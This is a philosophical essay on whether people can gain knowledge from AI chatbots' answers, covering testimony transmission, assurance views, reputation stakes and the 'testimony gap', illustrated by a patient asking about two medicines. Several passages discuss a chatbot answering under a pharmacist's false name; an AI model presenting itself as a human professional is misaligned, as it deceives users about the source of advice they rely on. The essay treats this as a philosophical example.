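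This repair preserves the idea that testimony transmits knowledge, but it no longer supports the argument against AI speakers. If pharmacologists tested the patient's two medicines together and published the result, and a chatbot learned to answer from what they wrote, the patient can get their knowledge through the chatbot even if it has none. Faulkner's weaker principle excludes only claims that nobody earlier in the chain knew. Such claims used to be rare, but the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 contain theorems that no person had proved before. Under Faulkner's principle, a mathematician who takes an AI model's word for one of these theorems could not get testimonial knowledge of it, however good the model's record, though under Lackey's view she could.

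Carter and Nickel devised a human case with the same structure. A theory predicts a particle whose existence would count against a certain religious doctrine. Three excellent physicists who believe the doctrine receive generous, unconditional grants from a religious foundation. One of them observes the particle and submits a paper to *Nature*. The other two referee it, repeat the experiment and confirm the result. None of the three believes that the particle exists. Stella, who now teaches physics to older pupils, reads the paper and tells her class that it does. Her pupils seem to learn this, although nobody in the chain believed it.

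Tyler Burge, who had earlier defended a chain principle, responded to such cases in 2013 by attributing the knowledge to the whole chain. He notes that mathematical proofs and scientific explanations often work this way, because no single person controls all the parts. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic, since an instrument that reports its readings in ordinary language can give people knowledge without anyone insisting that the instrument knows. Burge's version also does little to exclude AI. If a chain of people can have knowledge that none of them has individually, presumably so could a chain that includes a model, the people who wrote its training text and the people who tested it.

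Audi's own reply is more useful to the patient. He supposes that Stella would teach whatever the school required, true or false. If her pupils rely on her word alone, they do not know what she tells them, because they could easily have formed a false belief in the same way, which makes their belief unsafe. If they also have reason to think that the school requires only truths to be taught, they do know, but not from testimony alone. Peter Graham objects that by this standard almost nothing learned in a classroom would count as testimonial knowledge. That is a good objection to Audi's use of the word "testimonial", but it does not answer his worry about safety. The patient does not know that her medicines are safe if the chatbot would have said "safe" even about a dangerous pair. She can know if she has good evidence that it would not have, and whether her knowledge counts as testimonial should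 hardly matter to her.

Sebastian Kletzl suggests instead that Stella knows what she is really asserting. A lecturer on Plato's *Parmenides* often leaves out the words "Plato says", and on his reading Stella likewise means "according to the biologists". Carter and Nickel answer that pupils in a science class take the claim at face value and that Stella does nothing to qualify it. Kletzl's reading suits a chatbot summarising a drug leaflet it has just opened. But when a model answers from its training alone, there may be no particular author to attribute the claim to.

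### Knowledge from a false premise

The transmission principle has a counterpart for reasoning. It seems that if a person knows q, and believes it solely by competent inference from p, then she must also know p. Baggio's *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* treats both as counter-closure principles. Closure principles state that knowledge extends from premises to what a person competently deduces from them, while counter-closure principles trace it back from conclusion to premises. Baggio rejects all counter-closure principles.

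Baggio's counterexample to the version for inference comes from Ted Warfield. A man with a meeting at 7 p.m. looks at his expensive watch, sees that it is exactly 2:58, and infers that he is not late. It is actually 2:57. His premise is false, so he does not know it, but he surely knows that he is not late. According to Baggio, this is because if the man discovered the error, he could fall back on a nearby truth that his evidence also supports, that it is about 2:58. Baggio contrasts this with a student who sees her classmate Nogot driving a Ford, assumes it is his, and infers that someone in the class owns a Ford. Nogot does not own one, but another classmate, Havit, does. Her conclusion is true, but she does not know it, because without the belief about Nogot she has nothing to support it.

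The same test applies to the chatbot that answered under a pharmacist's name. The patient's premise, that a pharmacist told her the medicines are safe, is false. Suppose she found this out. If she has good reason to think that the pharmacy checks whatever answers questions on its website, she could still trust the answer because it came from the pharmacy's system, and her case is like the watch. But if all her confidence came from what she knows about pharmacists, she would have no reason left to believe the answer, and her case is like the Ford, however accurate the chatbot is. So the false name can prevent her from knowing that the medicines are safe even when it does not make the answer any less likely to be true.

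Counter-closure is much less of a threat with a labelled chatbot. A reductionist patient uses the chatbot's record and its answer to infer that her medicines are safe. She can know both premises herself, so the principle for inference is satisfied. The principle for testimony covers only beliefs that rest solely on what a speaker said. Her belief also rests on evidence about the speaker, so that principle does not apply, and the chatbot need not know anything. Baggio acknowledges that some will object on these grounds.

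Baggio's main AI example is an invented system called HealthBot-X. A patient named Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for more than five years, and no specialist can explain them. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and medical history into the system, which suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors accept the suggestion, confirm it and treat him successfully. Baggio thinks the case has the same structure as Stella's, because in both cases listeners learn from a competent source that lacks the relevant belief.

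One might object that the doctors learned the diagnosis from the antibody test, not from the AI. Baggio replies that they probably wouldn't have ordered the test without the AI, and that the AI had already given them a basic understanding, which the result deepened. But a stranger's wild guess could have prompted the same test, and until the result came back, the doctors may have had only a promising hypothesis. Stella's pupils, who check nothing, are better evidence that a speaker without knowledge can give it to others.

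### What a model inherits from the people who knew

If a model can be a source of knowledge, the knowledge may still be of a limited kind. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes externalist justification, which a belief can have by coming from a reliable source, from internalist justification, which requires access to good reasons. Hila argues that models come close to meeting the externalist standard but not the internalist one, because they have no reflective grasp of why their output is true. They pass on information whose basis people established earlier. Hila fears that people who settle for correct answers will stop trying to understand them, and that if this happens on a large scale, society will produce less knowledge of the reflective kind.

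The contrast matters less to the patient than it seems to, because she probably could not explain why the medicines are safe after hearing it from a human pharmacist either. Hila allows that someone without direct reasons for a claim may assess the reliability of its source instead, and she can do that with a person or a chatbot. The fear is more convincing for the pharmacist, whose job includes knowing why the medicines are safe. If pharmacists also took the chatbot's word, the patient would have nobody to ask when an answer looked odd. However, Hila's claim about an earlier basis is out of date as a description of models. The proofs in OpenAI's manuscripts were new, and a reader who follows one learns why the theorem is true.

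In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Brett Reynolds argues that models can inherit the effects of human correction, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability. When doctors report a harmful drug interaction, for example, publishers correct the leaflets, later authors repeat the correction, and a model trained on those texts may keep its effects. Reynolds stresses that training on human writing does not guarantee this. A model trained on dense propaganda also inherits the patterns of its sources, but the need to persuade an audience shaped those sources more than the facts did. Even when the sources are good, Reynolds expects models that answer from training alone to preserve the general patterns of a field better than exact quotations, author lists and identifiers, which readers need to check a claim.

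Live answerability requires that a new discovery can still change the output. If regulators find tomorrow that the patient's two medicines are dangerous together, a model that cannot look anything up will keep giving the old answer, while one that consults a current database may change its answer. The models' past records would not reveal this difference, which is why Reynolds separates answerability from reliability. A pharmacist who has read nothing since qualifying is in much the same position as the model without a database, so the distinction does not neatly divide people from machines. Unlike the model, however, she takes part in the exchange as a speaker who can accept responsibility for what she says.

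### Four ways to classify the answer

The most familiar alternative to treating a chatbot's answer as testimony is to treat it as an instrument reading. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, describes Ernest Sosa's account, on which people may trust their senses by default but need some rational basis for trusting an instrument, which they get by using it repeatedly and finding it right. Sanford Goldberg separates beliefs based on instruments from beliefs based on testimony because only a testifier can be fully assessed for rationality and responsibility. He observes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way they used the program. Elizabeth Fricker similarly calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", but thinks a traveller who discovers they are automated still has her basis for believing them.

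On this classification, the patient may conclude that her medicines are safe if she has good grounds for thinking the chatbot reliable on such questions, but she has no default right to believe it. Her own experience may give her only weak grounds, because a chatbot, unlike a calculator, can be right every time she checks it and still be wrong about a rare medicine. Freiman objects that theories of instruments deal with signs such as fuel gauges and charging lights, and neglect content expressed in sentences. This is not quite fair to Sosa, who describes an instrument's readings as answers to questions. But sentences do bring problems that gauges lack. For example, "safe together" might mean safe for most adults, which may not include the patient.

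Freiman's first proposal was a new category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that come from a non-human source but have content in natural language. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, then set three conditions for what he calls AI-testimony:

- The output states a proposition or lets the listener infer one, as drivers infer "clear the way" from a siren.
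- An AI generated the content and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved. This excludes a defibrillator's recorded instructions, and also a brother's text message that a phone reads aloud.
- Receiving it is much like receiving testimony from a person, which is a matter of degree.

Freiman's formal definition adds that the proposition is true, and treats these conditions together as enough for knowledge. They cannot be enough, because a chatbot that chose between "safe" and "dangerous" at random would meet all of them whenever it was right. The patient may therefore conclude that she has received AI-testimony and that, as Freiman holds, any responsibility for it lies with the people and institutions behind the system. She needs evidence that the chatbot is reliable, which the definition leaves out, before she concludes that the medicines are safe. The definition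 also does not distinguish the labelled chatbot from the one with the false name, except that the disguised one meets the third condition more fully.

Christopher Green thinks no new category is necessary. He argues that beliefs we get from machines and from people can have the same content and epistemic status, and that the listener forms them with the same ability and has the same experience. Freiman objects that this would blur the difference between human and non-human agents by attributing intentions to machines. But Green is comparing the listener's beliefs, and two beliefs can be alike in all those ways even if only one of the speakers intended anything.

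*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) classifies what people get from chatbots through make-believe as quasi-testimony. Many theories of language imply that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because the chatbot does not intend to communicate, does not follow conventions, or lacks the right causal connection to what the words are about. People still use the output sensibly, and Mallory's explanation is that they are playing a game of make-believe. An actor can use a banana as a dagger if the audience imagines it to be one, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Similarly, a chatbot's text can be a prop in a game in which somebody answers questions. Some such games teach people about the real world. Someone told that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine a boot, but learns where Crotone is.

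Within the game, an adviser has told the patient that her medicines are safe. To conclude that they really are safe, she needs the program's output to correspond systematically to the facts, as a calculator's does, unlike a Ouija board's. A patient who believes that a pharmacist wrote to her is not playing the game, and Mallory accepts that such people are mistaken. He compares them to someone who wrongly takes the film *Fargo* to be based on true events and comes to believe, correctly, that Fargo is in North Dakota. He says internalists and externalists will disagree about whether that person has knowledge.

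The fictional reading depends largely on the claim that the output is literally meaningless. Reynolds cites Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who argue that a model's words can refer to things because of the words' history among human speakers. If they are right, the patient can read the sentence as ordinary English and need not pretend. Reynolds adds that the fictional reading does not help answer the practical question, since the same words can be correct in the game and false about the world.

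In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, the 2026 Virginia Tech thesis, Bell argues that revised concepts such as Freiman's do little to answer the questions people actually have, such as which AI to rely on. Bell recommends treating an AI as a human testifier only for modelling, much as a physicist treats gas molecules as billiard balls. This draws on the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted the features of an analogy into those the two things share, those they do not, and those still to be investigated. Molecules move and collide like billiard balls, but they have no colour, and nobody who uses the model thinks they do.

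The patient would imagine a human adviser who, like the chatbot, has read an enormous amount, has never examined a patient, and sounds equally sure whether right or wrong. She would then ask what she could conclude from his answer. She might take his word about two common medicines but want a second opinion about a rare one, and she could treat the chatbot's answer the same way. The method is limited by how well she can tell which features the adviser and the chatbot share. If she would believe the adviser partly because he could lose his licence for a careless answer, she has to leave that reason out when judging the chatbot.

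## The assurance view: belief on a speaker's word

A pharmacist who could lose her licence over a careless answer has a motive to be careful, and her patient can count that motive as evidence that the answer is true. Defenders of the assurance view think the patient also has a different kind of reason to believe the answer. When the pharmacist told her that the two medicines are safe together, she took responsibility for the truth of that claim, and the patient may believe it because the pharmacist gave her word. If they are right, a chatbot could match the pharmacist's record exactly and its patient would still lack this second reason.

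### Why a speaker's word might not be evidence

Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, developed an idea of Angus Ross's into the best-known form of the view. Peter Graham sets out one of Moran's arguments in *The Exchange of Words*, a review of Moran's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A detective who finds a footprint has evidence that someone was there. If she learns that somebody left it on purpose to make her think so, the footprint is much weaker evidence. Speakers also choose their words on purpose, usually to get a listener to believe something. Moran argues that if their words were only evidence of what they believe, listeners should treat them as tainted. Listeners would do better to watch how people behave, and best of all to read their minds.

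Graham answers that we distrust the footprint because we imagine someone framing an innocent man. We would react differently if someone had left it to help us. Walkers trust a pile of stones more once they know that somebody built it to mark the path. Graham adds that we can learn a great many of a person's beliefs only by asking. So people's words may still be evidence even though they speak deliberately.

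Moran's positive proposal, which does not depend on the footprint, starts from a pair of cases by the philosopher Paul Grice, retold in Faulkner's (2020) *Testimony and Trust*. Someone wants Mr X to know that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X. A photograph would inform Mr X even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would inform him only if he worked out what the person who drew it wanted him to believe, and treated that wish as a reason to believe it. Moran asks why Mr X should treat the wish as a reason, since one person's wanting another to do something is not generally a reason to do it. He answers that the speaker not only wants to be believed but also openly makes herself accountable for the truth of what she says, which gives the listener a right to complain if it is false or if she cannot back it up.

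This is why Moran separates believing a speaker from believing what she says. In Graham's example, someone with a strong Scottish accent says that he is Scottish. A listener who believes it because of the accent is not taking his word for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of the assurance view also argue that an assurance cannot be evidence because nobody can give one by accident, whereas a fingerprint shows who was in a shop whether or not the person meant to leave a print. That conclusion does not seem to follow, because a bet is evidence of what the gambler expects even though nobody can place one by accident, at least in the ordinary sense.

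### Telling as an invitation

Suppose a woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him it is noon. On the definition of telling in Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), she wants him to get a reason to believe her just by recognising that she intends to give him one. If he does not understand what she is doing, she has only tried to tell him. Once he understands, she has told him, and he has access to an entitlement to believe her, which he acquires only if he also trusts her.

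Hinchman uses "trust" to mean willing dependence on someone, by a person who would stop depending on her if he had evidence that she did not deserve it, but who needs no evidence that she does. He compares this with memory. A man who remembers eating cereal for breakfast doesn't reason that his memory is generally good, that he seems to remember eating cereal, and that he therefore ate it. He just trusts his memory, and if it is in fact reliable about such things, his belief is warranted.

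Hinchman illustrates the difference between telling someone something and merely asserting it in her presence with the example of a couple driving home from a visit to the woman's parents. Stephen thinks Anna was cruel to her mother, Martha. If he tells her so, she will object that he is accusing her, and they will argue. So he muses, as though to himself, that Martha looked sad when they left and that some of Anna's remarks did seem a bit cruel. If this works, Anna thinks she has overheard a private thought. She has evidence of what Stephen believes, and may come to agree with him, but he has not invited her to take his word for it, so she has no special right to make him justify it. Hinchman argues that if telling worked only by supplying evidence, Stephen would gain nothing from the musing tone, since Anna would get the same evidence either way.

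This last step is doubtful. Even if both remarks gave Anna the same evidence, Stephen would have a good deal to gain, because a murmur is less likely to start a row than an open accusation. The example does show that people treat the two acts differently, and that a speaker can assert something while declining to stand behind it to a particular person. People also do this openly. For example, someone might say that the ancient Greeks already discussed the Liar Paradox, then add "don't take my word for it" and name a book to check. On Hinchman's account, this speaker has withdrawn the telling but kept the assertion.

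Telling someone something sets up a relation with three features. The person told can hold the speaker to account for her reasons, and can complain that she misled him if she has none. (Robert Brandom attaches a similar duty to assertion in general; Hinchman thinks the speaker owes it only to those she tells.) The speaker may also feel slighted if he refuses to believe her. She has no such grievance if he doubts the time she gives only because he saw her bang her watch against a lamp-post, or if an eavesdropper disbelieves her.

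The remaining feature is that the listener can pass a challenge back to the speaker. Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* gives the example of a friend, Frost, who says that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If Macy later questions this, the listener need not search the shelves. He can reply that Frost told him, and Frost is then responsible for giving the reasons. Hinchman points out that a listener who demanded those reasons himself would not be taking the speaker's word. He therefore expects the demand to come mainly from third parties, and the listener to turn to the speaker for help in meeting it.

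A listener who passes a challenge back to the speaker still bears some responsibility for believing him. In their draft paper *Why Take Our Word For It?*, Maitra and Nolan (2008) imagine that Irene recommends a short cut to Dean and they end up lost. "Betsy told me" is a poor excuse if Dean has never heard of Betsy, but a much better one if Irene adds that Betsy has always given her good directions. This suggests that Irene remained responsible for choosing whom to believe. Similarly, a patient who took a dangerous combination of medicines on a stranger's word could blame the stranger, but her friends would still ask why she had believed him.

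### What turns an assurance into a good reason

A liar can give his word too, since he can intend his listener to believe him and to recognise that intention, and can present himself as answerable for the truth. Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, calls this the problem of empty assurance. The problem also arises with honest speakers who are in no position to know. Every version of the view has to add something that separates a good assurance from an empty one.

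On Schmitt's reading in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Moran's account has two stages. The speaker's assurance is enough to give the listener a reason of some sort, and background conditions then settle whether it is a good one. Moran's example is a person who overhears the words "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain". Until she knows whether the speaker is reporting on the weather or practising his vowels, she can't even ask whether he is reliable. Once he has given his word, the reason is good if he is sincere and has done what he should to find out whether the claim is true. Sincerity here involves more than believing what one says. Graham points out that a lawyer may have an excellent argument for a claim she doesn't believe, while someone else may believe a claim and only pretend to have an argument for it. The listener benefits from the argument, so sincerity about having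 one matters most to Moran.

Hinchman's requirement is closer to reliability. Trust gives no warrant if the speaker is untrustworthy on the subject, or if there is good evidence of this that the listener ought to have. The standard varies with the topic. A colleague who says it has started to rain deserves belief, but one who announces what consciousness is shows by her confidence that she doesn't appreciate how hard the question is. Hinchman leaves open whether "untrustworthy" means that the speaker is in fact unreliable or only that the evidence suggests she is, though he leans towards the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists his 2014 paper and Moran's 2018 book among the versions of the assurance view that require a reliable speaker.

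If reliability is what counts, the speaker's own belief need not be warranted. Hinchman accepts that she could give her listener an entitlement she lacks herself, so on this point he sides with Lackey against the transmission principle. But unlike a reliabilist, he thinks the listener must exercise judgement in trusting, even if only by being ready to stop trusting. Quinn, who would believe anything Kevin said, does not trust him in this sense and so gains no warrant, however reliable Kevin is.

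Faulkner looks for the missing element in the listener's attitude. A listener who trusts a speaker expects her to tell the truth partly because he is depending on her for it, and he presumes that his dependence will motivate her to do so. Faulkner contrasts two cases that the listener may be unable to tell apart. In the good case, the speaker knows the answer, sees that the listener needs it, and tells him partly for that reason. The listener's trust connects him to her knowledge, so his belief is justified. In the bad case, she is lying or doesn't know, so his belief is reasonable from his perspective but not justified.

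In his summary for *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust* (Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues, 2012), Faulkner explains that such trust matters because listeners want information while speakers want influence. A listener therefore needs some reason to think that this particular statement expresses knowledge, but it is hard to see how trust provides one. Faulkner says that evidence of general truthfulness can help trust flourish, but that trust ultimately rests on something like an optimistic view of the world. Optimism may explain why a patient believes a pharmacist, but it doesn't make the medicines any more likely to be safe.

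Benjamin McMyler's version relies most on the personal relation between speaker and listener. As Nickel explains it, a speaker's assurance is a reason that exists only because she gives it to someone who recognises her authority to give it. Only the person addressed can use it as an assurance, whereas anyone who observes a piece of evidence can use it. McMyler thinks only this explains why a listener may refer challenges back to the speaker. If Frost's statement were just evidence, the listener would have gathered it himself and ought to defend his own conclusion.

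McMyler holds that trusting a speaker involves believing that she is telling the truth, and that her act of telling justifies this belief. Faulkner replies that a liar and an honest speaker can perform the same act, so the act alone cannot give the listener a reason to think the speaker is honest. The objection seems right. If McMyler answers that a liar lacks the authority he claims, then authority has to include honesty and competence, and the listener needs some basis for thinking that the speaker has them.

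### The eavesdropper

In an example of Lackey's, Ben and Kate think they are alone in their office building, and Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern. Kate believes him, and so does Earl, who is secretly listening. Earl knows exactly as much as Kate about Ben's reliability, and neither has any reason for doubt. Lackey thinks that Earl's belief is as well supported as Kate's. Ben gave his word only to Kate, so his assurance seems to make no difference to how well her belief is supported.

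Ross and Hinchman can point out that Kate, unlike Earl, can complain to Ben if he was careless, and that Ben can feel slighted if she doubts him. Lackey questions even this difference, since Earl might also resent being misled. Schmitt thinks defenders of the assurance view can maintain that Kate's complaint is special, but agrees with Lackey that it has no bearing on whether there is an affair. Nickel cites some evidence, from a 2015 study by John Turri, that people do not ordinarily think bystanders may pass challenges back to a speaker. He suggests that privacy may explain this, because demanding reasons from someone who wasn't talking to you is prying.

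Another reply is that both listeners have good reasons of different kinds. Earl reasons from what he knows about Ben, while Kate simply trusts him. This is consistent, but suppose neither of them knows anything about Ben, who is in fact reliable. On Hinchman's view, Kate's trust still gives her warrant, while Earl has none because he has only Ben's assertion. It is hard to believe that a stranger's remark can give warrant to the person he is talking to but not to someone listening behind the door. Hinchman can soften this a little, since he allows that a writer may address all the readers of a journal at once. If a pharmacy published its answers for anyone to read, later readers might count as people it had told.

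Moran replies that Earl's reason depends on Kate's, since Earl has something to assess only because Ben was seriously telling somebody something. Schmitt objects that this would be equally true if Earl's reason were ordinary evidence. Moran's claim may also be false. If Earl discovered that he had overheard a student answering an exam question, he might become less confident in the answer, but he would not conclude that he had never had any reason to believe it.

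According to Graham, Moran thinks that Kate and Earl get the same reason, and most readers have misunderstood him on this point. Only the police can enforce a speed limit, but other drivers also expect traffic to keep to it, because they know the police can. Similarly, Earl knows that Kate could hold Ben to account, so he can infer that Ben probably has good grounds. This completely solves the eavesdropper problem, but it turns the assurance into a sign that the speaker has taken care. Graham remarks that philosophers who use "reason" and "evidence" interchangeably could call the assurance a distinctive kind of evidence.

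### Whether the assurance does any work

Lackey's more general challenge is a dilemma: the personal relation between speaker and listener either fails to produce warrant or is unnecessary because the speaker's reliability already produces it. If a speaker's word were enough by itself, an ignorant speaker could give a listener warrant just by assuring her that something was true. Maitra and Nolan use the example of Dean, who tells Irene that a tree is a scribbly gum, a kind of eucalyptus. If Irene has ample evidence that he knows nothing about trees, his assurance won't give her knowledge. So defenders add that the speaker must be reliable. But if Dean is reliable and Irene has evidence of it, his record gives her warrant even if he just says what the tree is, without assuring her.

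Schmitt supports the first half of the dilemma by arguing that a speaker who takes responsibility can't be offering to have checked her facts, because by the time she speaks she either has or hasn't. She can offer to accept the consequences if she turns out to have been careless. But someone who decided what to say by tossing a coin could make the same offer, and it would give the listener no reason to think the statement was true.

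He also rejects the comparison with promising that Moran and Hinchman both use. A half-hearted promise binds as firmly as an emphatic one, whereas a stronger assurance gives a better reason for belief. A promise also binds someone who made it irresponsibly, but by Moran's own account an irresponsible assurance is not a good reason for belief. In both respects an assurance is more like evidence than like a promise.

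Faulkner replies that not every reason for belief has to be evidence, and that a listener who has plenty of evidence about a speaker can still base her belief on the speaker's word. This plausibly describes how people believe their friends. Lackey questions whether such a belief is any better supported. She argues that someone who trusted without first distinguishing reliable people from unreliable ones would be right only by luck, and Faulkner accepts that listeners may always have enough background evidence to justify believing what they are told. If so, an assurance changes what the belief is based on without making it more likely to be true.

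Hinchman later suggested that a speaker who gives an assurance takes responsibility for meeting the listener's standard. Nickel illustrates this with an example adapted from Krista Lawlor. Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are still safe to eat, and a brain scanner tells him, correctly, that Serena believes they are. That may not settle the question for him, because he has recently had food poisoning and her standards may be lower than his. If Serena assures him that the food is safe, however, she takes responsibility for its being safe by his standard. If her own standard were stricter than his, she could even give this assurance while doubting that the food was safe by her own. Similarly, a pharmacist who knows that a patient has weak kidneys should not tell her that a drug combination is safe merely because it is safe for most adults.

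This is an advantage of being spoken to, and it explains why an eavesdropper can sometimes learn less. If Ben had chosen his words to suit what Kate already knew, Earl might have misunderstood them. But an answer fitted to the patient's needs is better because it is more likely to be true of her. A reliabilist can agree, adding only that the relevant record is the pharmacist's record with patients like this one.

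A listener also has to combine an assurance with everything else they know. Maitra and Nolan imagine two walkers at the foot of a hill. Betsy has assured them that one route is the best, but it looks unpromising from below. If her word were evidence, they could weigh it against what they see. If it is something else, defenders of the assurance view need to explain how much weight it should get, and Maitra and Nolan have not found such an explanation. The odds calculation can't include it either, unless it affects the likelihood ratio.

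Nickel worries about people whose assurances seem to deserve trust but don't. In 2011 investigators found that Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean, had based much of his work on fraudulent data. His colleagues and doctoral students had believed him, and he had the training, publications and reputation that usually justify belief. Nickel objects that the assurance view seems to endorse their trust, when science ought to demand independent checks. Any theory that lets people rely on experts will sometimes endorse trust in a fraud, but a theory that treats checking as a failure to take someone's word fits science especially badly.

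Three-year-olds learn from what their parents tell them, and the assurance view, like reductionism, has trouble explaining how. To recognise an assurance, a child must understand that the speaker intends her to recognise his intention about her beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research in developmental psychology suggests that children usually can't think about other minds in this layered way until they are five or six.

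### Reputation as a stake

Maitra and Nolan agree that speakers stake something on what they say, but argue that this is ordinary evidence. Listeners are more likely to believe people who have been right before. A speaker who wants people to believe her in future therefore risks her reputation whenever she tells them something, which gives her a reason to get it right. On their staking view, her willingness to take that risk is evidence for what she says, just as a bet on rain is some evidence of rain, and a larger bet is better evidence.

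This explains much of the assurance view's appeal. People rely more on friends than on passers-by, and friends have more to lose by misleading each other. Saying "Take my word for it" gives the speaker more to lose. An anonymous source risks less than a named one, so readers are right to be more cautious. Someone who speaks at gunpoint or in his sleep stakes nothing, because he isn't choosing his words with his reputation in mind. Earl can use the evidence as well as Kate can, since anyone might know what Ben risks with her.

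A stranger who gives directions in the street has almost no reputation to lose with the person asking, yet people find their way by such directions every day. Maitra and Nolan answer that speakers are accurate partly out of habit, since working out the risk each time would be tiresome. They add that listeners also have other evidence, such as the fact that most people tell the truth when they have no reason to lie. These answers are sensible, but they make reputation one source of evidence among several, and it may be a minor one for most of what people learn from strangers.

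The odds calculation can show how much a stake adds. Suppose a pharmacist with nothing to lose would answer "safe" for 90% of safe pairs and 10% of dangerous ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. If concern for her reputation makes her check more carefully, so that she calls only 5% of the dangerous pairs safe, the ratio rises to 18. A patient who began at even odds should then be about 95% confident that the pair is safe, instead of 90%. But if the patient already knows this pharmacist's record, her stake adds no further evidence.

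On the staking view, answerability matters most to listeners who lack a good record of the speaker's past accuracy. On the assurance view, it also matters to listeners who have such a record, but the view's defenders have not shown that it makes those listeners' beliefs better supported. They have a better case that it changes what the listener is owed, including an explanation if the answer was wrong.

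### What a speaker has to be able to do

Put as conditions on the speaker, the different versions ask for quite different things, and an AI would have to meet those of a given version before a listener could take its word in that sense:

- For Moran, the speaker must freely and knowingly take responsibility for the truth of what it tells someone, which includes giving that person a right to complain. For the reason to be a good one, the speaker must also have the justification it claims to have, and must have taken proper care in forming its view.
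- Hinchman requires an intention to give the addressee a reason through her recognition of that very intention. The speaker must be trustworthy on the subject, which on the reading he favours means reliable, and should be able and willing to produce reasons when someone challenges the claim. His later work adds that it should fit what it says to the addressee's standards.
- Faulkner's good case needs a speaker that knows the answer, recognises that the listener depends on it for the truth, and tells her the truth partly for that reason.
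- On McMyler's version, the speaker must have the authority to give a particular person a reason to believe, and must be a proper target for the challenges she passes back.
- The staking view requires only that the speaker chooses whether to speak, has a reputation that can suffer, and cares enough about it to be careful.

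## Whether an AI can answer for what it says

Even the staking view, which has the weakest requirements for a speaker, requires one that can lose something by being wrong. Most philosophers who have written on the subject think that a machine cannot be morally responsible for anything it does. If they are right, nobody may be answerable when a chatbot tells a patient that her two medicines are safe together. Sparrow et al. argue that in that case the chatbot's answer by itself gives her no reason to believe it.

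### The testimony gap

Their argument extends an older problem. When a self-driving car kills someone, the car cannot take the blame, and its designers may have been unable to predict or control what it did. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow et al. think that a testimony gap comes with it:

1. To assert something is to perform an act for which the speaker is answerable.
2. A machine cannot be answerable for what it does.
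3. So a machine cannot assert anything, and its output is not testimony.
4. Words that nobody has asserted give no reason for belief or action.
5. So a machine's output gives no reason for belief until a person vouches for it.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats an assertion as a commitment. Someone who says that a wire is pure copper also commits herself to the claims that it conducts electricity and is not aluminium. She becomes responsible for defending what she said if anyone challenges it. For Brandom, understanding a claim means knowing what it commits a speaker to, including actions. He imagines a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire but is not about to grab a favourite toy and run. He thinks the child does not understand what the words mean.

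Sparrow et al. support the second premise with their own argument that holding someone responsible makes sense only if that person could feel remorse and suffer punishment. People use a person's face and voice to tell remorse from annoyance at the consequences, but they can't tell what a machine feels this way, if it feels anything. Sparrow et al. admit that this is controversial, but stress that their argument needs only the conclusion that machines are not full moral agents, which most writers accept for various reasons.

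A person vouches for a machine by taking responsibility for the quality of its output. Others may then rely on the output because they are really relying on her. Sparrow et al. think this explains why hardly anyone has noticed the testimony gap: by the time a machine reaches its users, someone else has almost always vouched for it. She need not be able to explain how the machine works. It may be enough that she has a record of sound judgement and has watched the machine get things right over a long period. But if the output turns out to be wrong, replying only that it came from the machine is an excuse. To justify herself, she would have to give her reasons for thinking the machine reliable. Because the community can also decide later that it should never have accepted her word, much as a later judge can reject a precedent, Sparrow et al. say that people can cover up the testimony gap but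 never close it.

### What a parrot's squawk licenses

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, and one of Brandom's own examples counts against that step. He describes a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" reliably whenever it sees something red. Brandom thinks the parrot labels things without describing them, because it has no idea that red things are coloured or that they are not green. But he allows that a person who hears the squawk may infer that there is something red in front of the parrot, just as she could from a photocell that responds to the right kind of light. She could use a human observer's report itself as a premise in her own reasoning, whereas with the parrot her premises are that it squawked and that its squawks correlate with red things.

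This difference is smaller than it sounds. Once the listener has inferred that something red is there, she can also infer that it is coloured and not green, because she has the concept of red even if the parrot lacks it. But she loses whatever depends on the parrot having a view. She cannot ask it whether the light was good, and if a friend doubts her, she has to defend the correlation herself because she cannot refer him to the parrot.

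The parrot example therefore supports the conclusion that a machine's output gives a different kind of reason, but not that it gives none. Sparrow et al. come close to granting this when they write that someone may observe a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track something, and form beliefs on that basis, for which she is responsible. A patient who relies on a chatbot's track record is doing exactly that. Yet they also write that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for it. This is too strong, since even the parrot's words can be evidence without anyone vouching for the parrot.

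Sparrow et al. could reply that a patient who relies on the chatbot's record has vouched for it herself. But vouching would then be little more than having evidence that a source is reliable and being ready to say so, and a thermometer would have just as large a testimony gap. A better defence is that hardly any patient has tested a chatbot on a thousand pairs of medicines. Someone else did the testing, and she must take that person's word for the result. Sparrow et al. conclude that people can rely on machines only as far as they trust each other, which is true for most users. But it would be just as true if machines could answer for themselves. Pharmacists can answer for themselves, and the patient still depends on an examining board's word that hers is competent.

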